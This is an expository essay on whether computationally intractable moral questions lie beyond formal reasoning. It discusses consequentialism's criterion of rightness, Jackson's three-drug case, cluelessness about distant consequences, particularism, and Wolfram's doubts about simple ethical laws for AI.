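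Two other defences of rational models have met resistance. The first is that people only behave *as if* they were doing the calculations. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, examine five meanings of "as if" and conclude that none avoids the problem, since something in the brain still has to produce the behaviour. The second is that people approximate the calculations with heuristics. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, instead recommend revising the theory of what people compute. If the original problem is also hard to approximate, a fast heuristic must sometimes give answers far from those the theory predicts.

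A revised theory might assume more structure in the problem. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes between asking how a limited agent should best depart from the ideal and asking whether any efficient algorithm can achieve it. It finds that processing evidence can remain hard even when only two signals are possible. It also cites Camara (2022) on choosing from an enormous menu of combinations. If the value of a combination splits into separate parts, the agent can make each choice separately, so the common habit of considering decisions one at a time may be a reasonable response to limited computing power.

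Recent AI systems provide another test of how well agents decide when to stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people with language models that write out their reasoning, including on puzzles about patterns in grids. Puzzles that take people longer also tend to take the models more reasoning, but on the same puzzle, people spend more time on attempts that succeed, while the models write more on attempts that fail. The models may be wasting effort on attempts they should abandon, but the paper notes that testing this would require measuring whether more computation still improves their chance of success.

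## Whether intractable questions of right and wrong lie beyond formal reasoning

A moral question can have an exact answer that no person or machine can work out in time. Theorems about hard problems describe limits on finding answers, so right and wrong might have a complete formal definition even if nobody can always apply it. Whether intractable moral questions lie "beyond formal reasoning" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to defining the answer or working it out.

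### Three claims in one phrase

| What the phrase might mean | What could support it |
|---|---|
| No formal statement captures which acts are right | Arguments that nobody can put morality into rules |
| A formal statement exists, but no algorithm applies it correctly to every case | Undecidability theorems, such as the one about halting |
| An algorithm exists, but none is fast on every case | Hardness theorems, most of which assume that P and NP differ |

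Undecidability and hardness theorems can't show that rightness has no formal statement, because their proofs require one. Madani, Hanks and Condon could prove that planning with hidden states and no deadline is undecidable only because they had defined exactly what counts as a successful plan. Stenseke's hardness results also start from formal versions of moral theories. The no-free-lunch theorems are about methods, so at most they show that nobody can discover what is right using a method that makes no assumptions.

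Two mathematical results bear on whether right and wrong can be stated formally. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of basic arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language, although a formula in a richer language does. The second result is that if there are infinitely many possible situations, nearly all ways of sorting acts into right and wrong have no finite statement, because there are uncountably many sortings but only countably many finite statements. This shows that morality could lack a finite statement, but it gives no reason to think that it does, since nearly all of these sortings follow no pattern and nobody has suggested that morality is like that. If the number of possible situations is finite, a long enough table can always state which acts are right.

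### A best move that nobody knows

Chess shows that a best move can be defined exactly and still be too hard to compute. A position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is lost if the player is checkmated or can only make moves that leave the opponent in a won position. Otherwise it is drawn. A best move is one that secures the best available result.

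Every chess position has a definite result with best play, because the drawing rules stop the game from going on forever and the result can be worked out backwards from checkmates and draws. Computers have tabulated these results for positions with up to seven pieces, ignoring castling. Nobody knows which of White's 20 possible first moves are best, but that doesn't mean none of them is.

Many philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. Critics of utilitarianism object that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every act for every person for all time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism replies that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick never asked people to do this. They offered overall utility as a criterion of rightness, as have most consequentialists since. Utility can determine which act is right even if nobody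 calculates it, just as the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight whether or not the golfer calculates any forces.

*Act-utilitarianism* (Bales, 1971) gave this reply its standard form. Critics had argued that utilitarian deliberation defeats itself, because someone who sits down to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man has in effect decided to let him drown. They also argued that calculating is itself an act, so it leads to the same regress as deciding how long to think. Bales answers that these objections may well count against utilitarianism as a decision procedure, but not as a criterion of right action. A utilitarian can call a procedure bad only because it fails to pick out the acts that would do the most good, so the objection already relies on the criterion.

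In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes people who would do more good by not calculating. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve, and a tightrope walker mustn't stop to reflect on the value of concentrating. Railton then imagines a demon who punishes humanity unless people reason like Kant, who based morality on duty instead of consequences. Consequentialists would then have a consequentialist reason to become Kantians. He concludes that whether an ethical theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it.

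A criterion can also help people choose a procedure. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher's rule of thumb picks the best crew 90% of the time and delays help by 20 minutes when it doesn't, while a full calculation always picks the best crew but takes 5 minutes. The rule loses 2 minutes on average, so it is better by the criterion of speed. The dispatcher can learn this from past calls. Without any evidence of how well a procedure did, the criterion wouldn't help anyone choose one.

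### Whether people can do what is best

A different objection relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) imagines playing chess against the world champion Anatoly Karpov. Some series of moves would beat him, and she is able to make each move in it, but she can't beat him because she doesn't know which series it is. Finding the act with the best consequences is usually even harder. So if people ought to produce the best consequences, they often have a duty to do something they can't do, which contradicts the principle.

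Erik Carlson replied in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999), comparing the problem to opening a safe with a ten-digit combination. You can open the safe in the sense that you can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, though with only one try your chance is one in ten billion. Howard-Snyder thinks this is the wrong sense of "can" for morality, since it would be unfair to blame you for failing. The philosopher Mason agrees that mere possibility is too weak a limit on what a theory can demand.

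Eric Wiland argues in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005) that if the right act is the one with the best consequences, people almost never act rightly, because there is almost certainly something better they could have done. For example, a 2,000-character email using only letters and spaces can be written in about 10^2,863 ways. Anyone can type any of these emails, and one of them might explain how to cure a disease.

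Consequentialists can answer that their criterion explains why a particular act, such as dialling a particular number, is the right one, and isn't an instruction to "produce the best consequences". The person is able to perform that act, so there is no contradiction, but Wiland's conclusion still seems very odd. A consequentialist might accept it and add that acts can be better or worse by degrees, so falling short of the best email ever written is nothing to be ashamed of.

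Neither side's position puts morality beyond formal reasoning. If Howard-Snyder is right, the best actual consequences are the wrong criterion, and we need one that accounts for what the agent knows. That criterion could be just as formal, such as expected value or whatever the best program for the agent's brain would choose.

### The doctor and the three drugs

Frank Jackson's case from 1991 is the best-known argument for judging acts by the evidence. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, retells it with numbers. Dr Jill has three drugs for her patient John. Drug B will certainly cure him but will have unpleasant side effects. One of A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which.

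| Choice | Possible values | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Drug B | +75 | 75 |
| Drug C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No drug | −50 | −50 |

Almost everyone thinks Jill should prescribe B, yet she knows B won't have the best result. If rightness depends on actual consequences, she should do something she knows is wrong. A would have the higher expected value only if she were more than 87.5% sure that it was the cure.

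Some utilitarians conclude that the right act is the one with the highest expected value. Others still judge whether an act is right by its actual consequences, but use expected value to decide what to do. Both groups hope to make utilitarianism practical, and Feldman argues that both fail. A doctor in the United States could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, which make about 288 million pairs before we consider doses. For each option, she would have to list every possible outcome and give each one a value and a probability. Feldman thinks her patient would die before she finished.

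Expected value makes Jill's problem easy only because the story includes the values and probabilities. For a million options with a thousand outcomes each, a computer can do the billion multiplications in about a second. But nobody has the values and probabilities to multiply, and computing exact probabilities from evidence is NP-hard in general.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart conceded that people must often make do with imprecise methods. Feldman answers that if guessing is acceptable, people could equally well guess which act has the best actual consequences. This goes too far, because judging acts by actual consequences and judging them by expected value can give very different advice to someone who has only rough information. Someone guessing which drug will turn out best would pick A or C, and would kill John half the time, while even a rough estimate of expected value leads to B. Feldman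 is right, however, that neither standard gives a method for every case.

Feldman also denies that maximising expected value keeps people free of blame. A drunken doctor who gives up calculating and hands over the first bottle he finds might happen to maximise expected value and still deserve blame. Depending on the situation, Feldman thinks people should sometimes ask an expert or follow conventional morality, sometimes might as well toss a coin, and occasionally should calculate.

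### Guides for people who are unsure

Holly Smith's book *Making Morality Work* (2018) tries to organise advice of this kind, and Graham (2019) sets out her system in a review with the same title. Smith distinguishes a weaker and a stronger sense in which a theory can be usable. In the weaker sense, people's beliefs need only lead them to a verdict, even a mistaken one. In the stronger sense, their beliefs must also be true, so that using the theory means complying with it. She argues that no plausible theory is always usable in the stronger sense, and that this is a failing of people, not of the theory.

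Uncertainty is a different problem for her, because someone who isn't sure which act meets the criterion can't derive any verdict from it. She therefore adds a ranked list of decision guides to the criterion. The top guide repeats the criterion, the next is to maximise expected value, and the last permits anything. People should use the highest guide they can. Jill can't use the top one, but she can use expected value if she has the probabilities. Without them, she might use a lower guide, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome, which again means prescribing B.

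People may also be unsure how to rank the guides, so Smith adds precepts for ranking them, maxims for ranking the precepts, and so on without end. The system helps anyone whose uncertainty stops at some level. Graham suspects that people usually become less certain as the questions become more abstract, in which case many would never reach a level that helped. He also thinks Smith's definition of usability is too strict. If a button has a 50% chance of doing good and otherwise does nothing, a utilitarian can surely work out that pressing it is a good idea.

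Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, goes further and argues that no moral theory is usable by everyone, even by people who know all the moral facts. He says that knowing a theory never settles what to do, which is unsurprising if what to do isn't a factual question. If he is right, a complete formal theory would still leave each person with a decision to make, however easy its calculations were.

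### Consequences that nobody can foresee

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that the problem with judging acts by their consequences is mostly a lack of information. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* explains, many acts affect who will be born, because a small delay can change which child a couple conceives. That child's descendants may go on affecting the world for as long as there are people, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

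Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, replies that many such cases are harmless. If we have no more reason to expect distant disasters from one act than from the other, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose helping a stranger is worth 1 more than walking on, and the unforeseeable effects of each choice independently follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of a million. Helping then has an expected advantage of exactly 1, but the chance that it turns out better is only about 50.00003%. So Lenman is right that we can hardly tell which act will have the better consequences, but one act can still be better on the evidence, as Greaves argues.

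Joanna Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* that people can have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to do more good. How much this helps depends on the size of the unforeseeable effects. With the numbers above, the total gain from always helping would match the typical random variation only after about two trillion choices. If the standard deviation were 100, this would take 20,000 choices. People can have good evidence of a policy's effects over a few years, but much less evidence of its effects over centuries.

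Greaves accepts that some cases, which she calls *complex*, are harder. In these cases, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no symmetry between them. For example, saving children's lives changes the size of later generations, which affects incomes and politics in ways that might be good or bad. The evidence may not support any precise estimate of these effects. If it doesn't, further calculation can't show which act is better, as with the walker's imprecise chance of rain. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

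Being unable to find the right answer doesn't mean there isn't one. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. Someone who can't prove that the world exists needn't conclude that it doesn't, and Dorsey argues that ignorance of consequences should trouble consequentialists no more than this. The comparison is a fair defence of consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, but it does little to help someone decide where to donate.

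Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises the deeper difficulty that only one of two alternative acts happens, so comparing their consequences requires a fact about what would have happened if the agent had done the other. If events depend partly on chance, there may be no such fact. A consequentialist could instead compare the probabilities of different futures, which is another formal criterion, or count only effects that come before someone else's voluntary act intervenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry says this second option would make moral judgements much easier to justify, but it is a long way from traditional consequentialism.

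### Judgement that no code captures

All these replies assume that some formal criterion exists. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell denied that moral understanding can be reduced to one. He argued that however carefully people write down what virtue requires, applying the rules mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. He drew on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2 and, after 1,000, writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing that this continues in the same way. Even following an explicit rule depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on correctly. McDowell concluded that judgement can be rational without a code. This is a good defence of uncodified judgement, but it doesn't prove that a code is impossible, since the example comes from arithmetic, where codes work very well.

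Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* relies on a different claim, that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. Borrowing a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Dancy gives a similar example about belief. The fact that something looks red is normally a reason to think it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that swaps the appearance of red and blue, the same fact is a reason to think it is blue.

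But a simple rule covers the example completely, which is to believe the colour you see if you haven't taken the drug and the other colour if you have. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can vary with context in this way and still follow principles. A particularist can answer that the exceptions have exceptions, because the drug might have worn off or the light might be coloured, and that no list of them is complete. That would be an argument against codes, but the fact that reasons vary isn't enough to establish it.

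In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected that people learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that there would be nothing to learn if right acts had nothing in common that we could describe without moral words. The no-free-lunch theorems support this argument. Suppose 40 yes-or-no facts describe each case, and a child hears verdicts on 10,000 of the trillion or so possible cases. If the verdicts followed no pattern, those examples would give no information about the rest, and two children who guessed independently would agree on new cases only half the time. People agree about ordinary cases much more often than that, so their judgements must follow some pattern.

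McDowell's defenders can say that only people who share a moral outlook can see this pattern, much as it may take a sense of humour to see what funny things have in common. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a neural network could learn to sort cases as people do without containing any principle that a person could read. A network with a billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes two gigabytes to write down. A description of that length would be formal but useless as a code of conduct. The learning argument shows that people's judgements have a pattern, but not whether the pattern is short or the judgements are correct.

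### Wolfram on simple principles

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubts on computational grounds that simple principles could govern the behaviour of AI systems. Singer's *Why are simple ethical laws unlikely to be true (NKS)?* quotes Wolfram's *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*. Wolfram starts from Gödel's work, which he takes to show that any finite set of axioms meant to define the integers will also allow other "wild things". He then appeals to *computational irreducibility*, his term for processes whose results nobody can predict faster than by running them. From this he infers that any set of laws will have unintended consequences.

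Singer objects that simple laws can generate enormous complexity, as Wolfram himself has shown. In Rule 30, one of Wolfram's best-known examples, each cell in a row is black or white. At each step, a cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise takes its left neighbour's colour. Starting from one black cell, this rule produces a pattern that looks random. So moral life could be complex even if its basic laws are simple.

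This is a good answer to the claim that simple laws couldn't describe ethics, but Wolfram's main worry is about what laws fail to rule out. The point about axioms is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to first-order logic. A stronger logic can uniquely describe the ordinary integers, and the unintended number systems have not caused errors in everyday arithmetic. Irreducibility also doesn't prevent anyone from proving particular facts about particular programs. A designer can prove that a drone's software never fires without an operator's permission, but can't prove the absence of harms that nobody has thought to specify. Wolfram may well be right that laws will always have surprising consequences, but the difficulty is knowing what to ask for, and informal rules have the same problem.

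### Starting with no moral knowledge

Citing the no-free-lunch theorems, Yudkowsky grants in *Could Anything Be Right?* that someone who knew nothing about morality would have no reason to favour any procedure for finding it. He adds that even deciding to think about the question would be no better for such a person than consulting a Ouija board.

The theorems apply here if the person considers every way of sorting acts into right and wrong equally likely, because learning the truth about some acts would then give no information about the others. Yudkowsky introduces the theorem as a fact about a universe with no patterns. One reader objected in a comment that we know our universe has patterns, and that the theorem should range over all utility functions instead. That change improves the argument, because even in a perfectly regular physical world, the person's methods will all do equally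 well if every way of assigning values to outcomes is equally likely.

However, knowing nothing isn't obviously the same as considering all moralities equally likely, because a person with no evidence might have no definite probabilities. That person would still have no reason to prefer one procedure to another, so Yudkowsky's conclusion holds, but it rests on the lack of reasons rather than on a theorem about averages.

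Yudkowsky denies that anyone is in this position, using an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson: someone who thinks beavers are white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds doesn't have beliefs about beavers at all. Similarly, a person who had no idea what would count in favour of an act being right wouldn't mean anything by "right". People who say they will know morality when they see it already have a test, even if they can't write it down. A test can be very useful even without a method for finding what passes it, as with tours that are easy to check but hard to find.

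Another commenter pointed out that a starting point can be arbitrary. Evolution gave people their moral intuitions, and a rule that came from human DNA might be no better justified than one found on a stone tablet. Yudkowsky's argument shows that moral inquiry has to begin from some beliefs and that people have such beliefs, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking those beliefs are true.

### Whether intuition could do better

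Intuition is faster than calculation, and the philosopher R. M. Hare held that people should usually follow their moral intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains that utilitarians can agree, because people who try to calculate utilities often make serious mistakes. These are reasons to prefer intuition to a slower procedure, but they don't show that intuition is free of the limits that may keep formal methods from always finding the right act.

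As with the halting problem, people could escape the limits on programs only if their judgement was reliable and involved something no computer can simulate. Missing information would be a problem even then. Jill can't intuit which drug is fatal unless she has picked up some clue.

A chess grandmaster can often see a good move at a glance, an ability that programs once seemed to lack. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to choose moves without searching ahead, by imitating the judgements of a program that did search. The network reached grandmaster strength in fast online games. Its skill works much like intuition, even though it chooses every move by ordinary arithmetic.

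The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert judgement, agreed in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular and the expert has had enough feedback to learn its patterns. A nurse who has comforted hundreds of frightened patients has had that feedback, and may know what to say to the next one without being able to explain why. Nobody has had such feedback on how a decision affects people born 500 years later, so an intuition about those effects deserves no more trust than a calculation based on the same evidence.
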